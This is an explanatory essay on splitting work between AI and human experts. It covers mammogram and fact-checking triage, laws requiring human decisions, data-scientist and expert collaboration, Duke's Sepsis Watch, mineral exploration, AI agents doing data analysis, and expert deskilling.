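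That estimate leaves out the cancers that screening had missed, which are the ones a better system should find. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* applied the software from the Swedish trial to Norwegian scans. The software gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. A newer version raised the figure for screen-detected cancers to 93.5%, while the figure for interval cancers barely changed, at 44.5%. Some interval cancers are probably too small to see at screening, or not there yet. Even so, more than half of the cases that the first readers missed will never reach a second reader who sees only top-scoring scans.

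*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* combined several studies of this kind of allocation and found that callbacks fell by 11%. Detection stayed about the same, as expected, because each study had set its threshold to preserve the programme's usual detection rate. Any hospital that adopts such a system will have to set its own threshold. Many Swedish regions have already started to introduce the procedure from the trial, according to Lund University.

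### When experts see only the hard cases

Giving the easy cases to the algorithm leaves the expert with the ones that take longer, so counting cases exaggerates the time saved. Suppose 90 of every 100 scans take one minute to read and the other 10 take six minutes. Automating the one-minute scans removes 90% of the scans but only 60% of the reading time.

Experts will also seem to get worse when the cases they receive are harder. The fact-checkers who worked without the AI were right on 69% of all statements, but on only 64% of those GPT-4o was most uncertain about. A manager who compared an expert's accuracy before and after allocation could mistake such a drop for a loss of skill. Experts' skills may also actually decline if they no longer practise on ordinary cases.

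Sending only some cases to the expert also changes how common the disease is among the cases they see. Suppose six women in every 1,000 have breast cancer, and radiologists start to read only the riskiest 100 scans, which include five of the six. The share of scans they read that show cancer rises from 0.6% to 5%. A radiologist who still expects cancer to be very rare will dismiss too many suspicious shadows. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by telling participants what share of the statements left to them was true. A hospital could similarly tell radiologists what share of the scans they read come from women with cancer.

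Another problem is that nobody checks the automated cases. If the AI becomes less accurate, perhaps because a clinic has bought a new scanner, the rule will keep automating cases using probabilities that are no longer calibrated. The simplest remedy is to send experts a random sample of the automated cases without marking them as easy. If the AI's accuracy on these cases fell from 95% to 85%, a sample of 100 would contain about 15 mistakes instead of five. The sample would also give experts some ordinary cases to practise on.

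### When the law requires a person

The law can rule out the most accurate allocation. In one of the child-protection trials, it prevented the researchers from testing a group in which decisions were based on the risk score alone. If a person must make every decision, the $V(x)$ rule no longer applies, and the only choice left is what to show that person.

When the AI could decide the cases it was confident about, seeing its probability barely helped fact-checkers with the rest. When the fact-checkers had to decide every case, seeing the probability raised their accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points, mostly because it helped with the cases that the AI would otherwise have decided. A three-level signal worked as well as the exact probability.

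Whether such a requirement improves accuracy depends on how good the AI is. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that having people decide every statement with GPT-4o's help is 0.8 points more accurate than using GPT-4o alone. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it is 3.4 points less accurate than using the model alone. Accountability may still justify the requirement, but accuracy no longer would in a task like this.

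A law that requires human oversight restricts automation less than one that requires a person to make each decision. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, generally gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, though it allows exceptions, such as explicit consent. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can monitor them, override their output and stop them. It does not generally require a person to decide each case, so a company could still automate the cases its algorithm classifies with high confidence if staff could check and reverse the results. The Act is stricter for some uses, such as identifying someone remotely from their face or other physical features, where two people must usually confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

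The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for the rules on most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

An official who approves every AI answer without reading the file satisfies a rule that a person must sign, but the accuracy is the same as with full automation. If lawmakers want real review, the official needs time, information that the AI lacks, and the authority to disagree.

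A duty to involve a person could apply to only one of the two possible answers. For example, a benefits office might be free to approve claims automatically but need a person to decide every refusal. It could then use the $V(x)$ rule for likely approvals and send every likely refusal to an official, along with the AI's probability.

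## How data scientists and experts organise joint work

Before a team divides scans between software and radiologists, someone has to decide what the software should predict, which records it learns from and who may switch it off. Neither data scientists nor experts can make all of these decisions well alone, because data scientists know how to build the model and experts know what its predictions will be used for.

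### Who decides at each stage

The table shows a reasonable way to divide decisions between data scientists and experts, and the mistake to expect when either group is missing. It is based more on interviews, fieldwork and past failures than on experiments.

| Stage | Who decides | Risk without the expert | Risk without the data scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | The expert, with whoever will act on the answer | An accurate answer that changes no decision | A question the data can't answer |
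| Defining the target | Both | A convenient stand-in, such as cost for illness | A definition nobody can calculate from the records |
| Preparing data | The data scientist, after the expert explains the records | Misread codes and gaps | False patterns from smoothing or pooling |
| Testing | The data scientist designs the test; the expert decides which errors matter | A good score on unimportant errors | Chance findings that pass for discoveries |
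| Putting into use | The people who run the daily work | Alerts that staff ignore | Use on cases unlike the training data |
| Monitoring | A named owner, with both parties reporting | Nobody notices that working practices have changed | Nobody notices that the scores have drifted |

Research questions often change during a project. In *How Data Scientists Work Together With Domain Experts in Scientific Collaborations*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2019) interviewed 16 data scientists and six biomedical scientists in the United States about 26 projects. In 22 of these, the team set out to answer a fixed question. Nine teams answered only that question, ten answered it and then moved on to new ones, and three switched to a different question. A team studying opioids began with addiction, then considered overdose, abuse and dependence, depending on what its data could show.

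Data scientists can find it exasperating when domain experts change the question during a project. In one project, a biomedical scientist wanted to plan resources for patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and the data scientists turned this into predicting how long each patient would survive. While the data scientists were still dealing with gaps in the records, the scientist started asking about stages of the disease. "We were lost in which model to build," one data scientist said. Mao and colleagues think that changing the question is often good for science, as long as the team has agreed procedures for discussing the change. One of their simpler suggestions is a shared page that lists the scientists' current questions and the ones the data scientists are working on. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts, so the sample probably over-represents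 collaborations that went well.

The two professions also tend to want different targets. Data scientists like predictions, which have mature methods and a standard score. A scientist studying whether cancer patients take their medication told the interviewers that biomedical problems rarely have a clear outcome to predict. The scientist wanted to know which intervention would help. A model could identify the patients who will stop taking their pills without showing whether reminders or cheaper pills would help them continue.

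Some developers try to leave experts out. In *When the Machine Meets the Expert*, van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman describe two years of fieldwork on a machine learning system for hiring at a large international organisation. The developers wanted knowledge that didn't depend on the recruiters' opinions, and planned to get the experts "out the loop". But the system also had to be relevant to recruitment, so the developers alternated between excluding and including expertise, and finished with a practice that relied on both machine learning and the recruiters' expertise. Working with the technology made developers and recruiters think harder about how they reached their conclusions.

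It is hard to see how the original plan could have worked, because a hiring model needs examples of good employees and somebody has to say who they are. Fieldwork of this kind can explain why the developers changed course, but it can't establish that the combined method picked better employees than the recruiters or the model would have alone. In *Artificial Intelligence at Work* (2022), which draws on three years with the vendor and its main client, van den Broek adds that the technology standardised working practices and changed the organisations' values.

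Projects can also include experts but ignore their knowledge. In 2022, Nithya Sambasivan and Rajesh Veeraraghavan published interviews with 68 AI developers whose projects depended on field workers to collect data. Many developers treated these workers as data collectors rather than as people who understood the subject. They blamed bad data on laziness or dishonesty, and responded with surveillance and game-like rewards. Blaming workers can hide flaws in how the data is collected. For example, a nurse may leave a box blank because the question makes no sense for that patient, and a developer who sees only disobedience will not learn that the form is wrong.

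At the testing stage, teams can focus too heavily on a single score. Some of the projects that Mao and colleagues studied were public contests that ranked teams on one measure. One organiser complained that everybody copied the best entry and adjusted it slightly, so they rose in the ranking but discovered very little. Organisers also ran useful rehearsals, in which one or two people tried a few algorithms before the contest opened. They used these to check whether anyone could answer the question in the time available and to set a baseline for later entries.

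Once a tool is in use, experts still have to decide how to treat its results. In another study published in 2022, Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina followed radiologists at a major American hospital who used AI to diagnose lung cancer or breast cancer, or to estimate the age of children's bones. In all three groups, the AI's results often differed from the radiologists' judgements with no explanation, which left the radiologists less certain. Only the lung specialists regularly used the results in their final judgements. They questioned each result and tried to relate it to what they knew, while the other two groups did not. This questioning seems valuable, but each group used a different tool, so the study can't show whether it caused the difference. The lung tool's results may have been easier to check.

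### Roles in mineral exploration

Caers assigns roles more explicitly than most. The proposed protocol for exploration has five steps:

1. Geologists interpret the existing data and state hypotheses in words and diagrams.
2. Numerical modellers turn each hypothesis into many quantitative versions and attach probabilities.
3. Geophysicists and other data specialists calculate what readings each version would produce, and test whether the real readings rule the hypothesis out.
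4. Specialists in simulation update the probabilities of whatever survives.
5. The team decides which data to collect next, or walks away.

Caers wants all of these people in the same room, and the third step is the best argument for that. Suppose a geologist proposes a pipe-shaped intrusion, the modeller allows only vertical pipes, and the readings rule out every vertical pipe. The geologist's idea may still be right, because nobody tested a tilted pipe. If the geophysicist only sends back a one-line report that the hypothesis failed, the team could drop a good idea. A geologist who is present can ask what the modeller assumed.

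Caers names a specialism for every step of the protocol except the fifth, the decision. The natural candidate to make it is whoever controls the drilling budget. That person also has to say what the next hole is for, because the goal changes during a project. Caers would drill first to eliminate hypotheses, then to measure the volume of the deposit, and only then to measure its grade. If the team hasn't agreed on the current goal, that disagreement will surface as an argument about where to drill.

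Large mining companies mostly work in sequence, with each department passing a single result to the next. If four models fit the readings equally well and each supports three interpretations, the person choosing where to drill sees only one of the twelve possibilities and can't tell that the other eleven exist. According to Caers, specialists in this arrangement also spend a lot of effort on details without knowing whether they affect the final decision. At one large company Caers knows, about 1% of the experts work in data science and 99% in the geosciences. At that ratio, a data scientist can't attend most discussions and will usually receive a finished product.

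KoBold Metals' *Working at KoBold* describes joint teams of geoscientists, data scientists and engineers, rather than separate departments working in sequence. The teams state their hypotheses, make predictions and design experiments to test them. This is a recruitment page, so it is evidence of how the company wants to work. During KoBold's season in Quebec, data scientists retrained models on each day's fieldwork, which suggests that the teams work this way at least some of the time. Nobody has tested both arrangements on the same ground, so it is unknown whether joint teams find more ore.

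Mao and colleagues cite experiments in which groups spent their time on information that everyone already had and neglected what only one member knew. In exploration, for example, only one geologist may have read an old report about the next valley. It would probably help if each person wrote down their hypotheses and probabilities before a meeting. This would also protect junior staff from anchoring on the most senior person's view.

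#### Two obstacles to the protocol

Caers thinks the main barriers are organisational. One is treating a geologist's uncertainty as a failure. Putting everyone in the same room could make this worse, because more people are watching. Managers could make it safer to admit doubt by recording the probabilities geologists give and scoring them against the drilling results.

The other barrier is money. Small companies that own one or two prospects do most exploration, and they often raise funds one hole at a time. A hole that disproves such a company's only hypothesis may end the business, however much it saves in later drilling. An investor who owned many prospects would welcome the same result, because the money could go to a better one.

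Caers therefore suggests that investors buy portfolios of prospects. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each prospect costs 1 to explore and has a 5% chance of a discovery worth 40. The average return is 2 for every 1 spent, but an investor in a single prospect loses everything 95% of the time. With 30 independent prospects, the chance of finding nothing falls to about 21%, and one discovery more than covers the cost of all 30. Real prospects are less independent than this, since a fall in the price of copper would hurt all the copper prospects at once. Caers admits that how to set up such funds "remains to be seen".

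### Sepsis Watch

Hospitals have published more than mining companies about how they share this work. Sepsis Watch, which Duke University Hospital in North Carolina launched in November 2018, is an unusually well-documented case. Sepsis can lead to organ failure and is the leading cause of death among hospital patients in the United States.

#### How clinicians shaped it

Front-line doctors proposed the project, and early on they shifted its focus from detecting sepsis sooner to following up after detection. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) explains that the clinicians believed most failures happened at follow-up, so most of the software tracks whether patients get their treatment. Figures from before the launch fit this view. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020)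 reports on 1,377 adults who developed sepsis in the emergency department. Staff took a blood culture within the three-hour limit for 90% of them, which suggests that someone had usually thought of infection. Only 62% received antibiotics in time, and only 51% received the blood culture, antibiotics and another required test.

Doctors don't agree on what counts as sepsis, so it was hard to define what to predict. A group of clinicians chose criteria that matched the treatment standard hospitals must report on to the government, and set the thresholds and time limits. This gave the data scientists a definition to work with, though it didn't resolve the disagreement among doctors.

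Clinicians also decided which errors mattered. An earlier warning system had produced more than 100 pop-ups a day for some patients, and staff had cancelled 86% of its notifications. The clinicians therefore prioritised avoiding false alarms, and accepted a model whose scores came without explanations. They agreed to limit high-risk alerts to four an hour, the most one nurse could handle. For three months before the launch, the model ran on live data without affecting care, while clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases to check the threshold.

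The model marked patients as high risk when their score exceeded 60%, but only 20% of them had sepsis or went on to develop it. The scores were therefore poorly calibrated, since the share would have been at least 60% if they were accurate. The application displays coloured cards instead of percentages, so the error is fairly harmless as long as nobody reads the underlying score as a probability. The model flagged about seven high-risk patients on an average day, of whom nurses could expect one or two to be real cases. About 14 other patients a day already met the criteria for sepsis.

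#### New work for nurses

To spare the emergency doctors another stream of pop-ups, the team gave the alerts to rapid response nurses, who normally treat deteriorating patients throughout the hospital. Their new duties were to:

- watch every emergency patient's risk on a tablet during a 12-hour shift, alongside their other work;
- telephone the emergency physician about each patient who was at high risk or met the criteria, without making the diagnosis themselves;
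- check that treatment happened on time, and write a note for the doctors who took over.

The nurses soon began reading each patient's chart before calling, which the designers hadn't planned. For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians a few months after the launch. Nurses grouped calls about patients in the same area, avoided shift changes, and mentioned the tests a doctor had already ordered to show that they had prepared. Doctors sometimes asked why the model had flagged a patient, which the nurses had no way of knowing. Some doctors worried at first that ignoring a call could lead to a lawsuit.

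Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation*, call this "repair work" because the system had disrupted relationships that somebody then had to mend. They found that this work was often hidden and undervalued. A project plan that counted only software development would have missed it. Many of the nurses still enjoyed the role and took pride in it. They became skilled at assessing sepsis remotely from records, a task nurses traditionally do at the bedside.

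Doctors trusted the model less than the nurses did. One doctor reported getting a call an hour after ordering every blood culture. The model's inputs included doctors' own actions, such as giving antibiotics, which made its predictions more accurate but meant that some alerts only repeated what the doctor already suspected. A model that relied less on such clues might have scored worse in testing but made the calls more useful. Sandhu and colleagues also found that nurses sometimes waited for more information before calling, which used up some of the warning time. After the interviews, the hospital stopped requiring calls about patients whose doctors had clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment. Four of the 15 interviewees had helped to design the system, so the nurses' praise may be a little too favourable.

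#### What the hospital measured

A committee of nurses, doctors and managers met monthly and received weekly figures on the number of alerts and whether patients got each part of the treatment in time. The developers remained responsible for the software and displayed its output on a large screen in their office. For the formal evaluation, the team chose timely treatment as the main outcome and planned to record deaths, intensive care, length of stay and possible overtreatment. BiotechHunter's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch* lists this trial as complete in July 2019, with 32,003 participants. The trial compares patients before and after the launch because the researchers expected nurses trained on the system to treat a control group differently too.

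The implementation study contains no clinical results. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which built the system, states that the hospital has doubled its compliance with the three-hour treatment standard since the launch, but gives no figures. Its claim refers to the quarterly reports that hospitals send to the government, which rely on a sample of charts. The starting point can't be the 51% recorded before the launch, since doubling that would exceed 100%. Even if compliance did double, some of the increase may have come from training, the weekly figures or the upcoming start of public reporting on sepsis care.

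A similar system in San Diego, where nurses also receive the alerts and decide whether to contact a doctor, provides better evidence on outcomes. Nurses contacted a doctor about roughly 55% of alerts, according to *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*. Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024) reports that the death rate fell by 1.9 percentage points across more than 6,000 admissions at two emergency departments. This was another before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the two hospitals could explain part of the fall. The model outputs "I don't know" when a patient is unlike those it was trained on.

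The work at Duke took about 8,000 hours of staff time, or roughly four years for one full-time employee, not counting students' time. Some of those hours went into infrastructure that later projects could use. In an April 2026 update, the Duke Institute for Health Innovation describes a newer model that predicts when hospital patients will deteriorate. The team checked its output throughout 2024 before putting the model into use in May 2025, a much longer trial than Sepsis Watch had.

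Successful alerts also make the model harder to monitor. If an alert leads to early treatment and the patient never develops sepsis, the record will show a high-risk patient who stayed well. If a data scientist retrains the model on such records, it will rate similar patients as low risk. Sendak and colleagues recognise this problem but leave the solution to future research. Clinicians can help by recording which treatments an alert prompted. Moving the model to a new site also requires new tests. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) assessed it in the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system.

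### When the data scientist is an AI agent

In 2019, Mao and colleagues expected automation to change these partnerships. They described tools that let a scientist upload data, name a target and leave the software to choose and tune a model. A biologist could try many versions of a question without waiting for a colleague. Most of them worked at IBM, which sells such a tool, but their prediction has held up well. AI agents can now write the code, run the analysis and draft the paper.

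Delegating to an agent instead of a data scientist removes delays, but it also removes a colleague who might have objected. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study used weak data and quickly dropped their most ambitious ideas. A human data scientist might have made the same choices, but would probably have had to defend them at the next meeting. The expert can restore some of that scrutiny by requiring the agent to stop and ask before it changes the target, discards data or abandons a hypothesis. Subject knowledge matters most in these decisions, and an agent that asked about everything would save very little time.

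The expert then has to check more work than they can read. Checking 30 papers at each stage, as Vaccaro and colleagues did with their agents' work, can catch only gross failures. A random sample of 30 will contain no errors about 4% of the time if the error rate is 10%, and about 21% of the time if it is 5%. If 1% of the results are wrong, the researchers would need to check about 300 to be 95% sure of noticing at least one error. They would do better to choose some cases deliberately, starting with those that affect the conclusion most.

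AI can also take over the routine data work of monitoring. Reviewers usually assess a minority of a hospital's sepsis cases three months after the patients go home, when the doctor may no longer remember them. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* describes a trial that randomly assigned physicians to this usual review or to a system in which generative AI assessed every case at discharge and gave feedback. The AI group had 180 patients and the usual-review group had 121. The AI system gives specialists the prompt outcome feedback they often lack, but clinicians still have to define proper care.

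### Do experts lose their skills?

Joint work also changes what experts practise. The most discussed evidence is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. Doctors at four Polish clinics found fewer adenomas when working without AI in the three months after the clinics introduced it, at the end of 2021, than in the three months before. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the drop.

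The study's design leaves other explanations open. All the clinics adopted AI, so no group of doctors carried on without it over the same winter. The patients also differed between the two periods. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and suggested that the doctors may have been busier or more tired.

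When doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also lower than the 28.4% before AI arrived. If AI helps doctors and nothing else had changed, that figure should have been at least as high as before. So either the doctors had become so much worse that AI couldn't make up for it, or changes in the workload and the patients explain some of the decline. The second explanation seems more likely to me than a large loss of skill within three months.

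Doctors may also have searched less carefully because they had got used to relying on the software. A reminder might reverse that change in attention, whereas a real loss of skill would need retraining. A better study would randomly assign clinics to adopt AI immediately or a year later, then test the doctors in both groups without it. Until someone runs one, the Polish results justify monitoring how doctors perform without AI, but they don't reliably show how much skill doctors lose.

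### Training specialists

Trainees may never acquire the skill in the first place, a different risk that Wu (2026) calls "never-skilling" in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*. An experienced radiologist has seen thousands of normal and abnormal scans, but a trainee who always has AI gets less practice struggling with difficult cases and learning why an answer was wrong. Wu proposes that trainees interpret a scan before they see the AI's assessment, then compare the two. The essay is an opinion piece without data, and Wu calls for research on whether AI helps or hinders learning.

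The proposal suits trainees better than experts. Veterinary radiologists who recorded an answer first became less willing to accept the AI's advice, even when it was right. This is a drawback in ordinary practice, but in training a supervisor can discuss the disagreement and reveal the correct answer, so trainees can learn from wrongly rejecting the advice.

Wu also wants trainees to study cases where AI failed. They are unlikely to see enough of these by chance. If six women in every 1,000 have breast cancer, a trainee who reads 2,000 mammograms will see about 12 cancers, and software that misses one in ten will miss about one of them. A hospital would need to collect its software's mistakes over several years to build a teaching set. The set should also include cases the software got right, or trainees will learn to reject the software's advice automatically.

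Geologists could practise in a similar way on old projects, assigning probabilities to several hypotheses before an instructor reveals the later drill holes one at a time. Data scientists should take part too, since Caers wants the two professions to learn each other's language without turning geologists into programmers. At Duke, doctors learned to evaluate models while data scientists learned about sepsis and the hospital's records. Before introducing AI, a company should run such an exercise and keep the scores, because without that baseline it can't tell later whether its geologists have lost skill.
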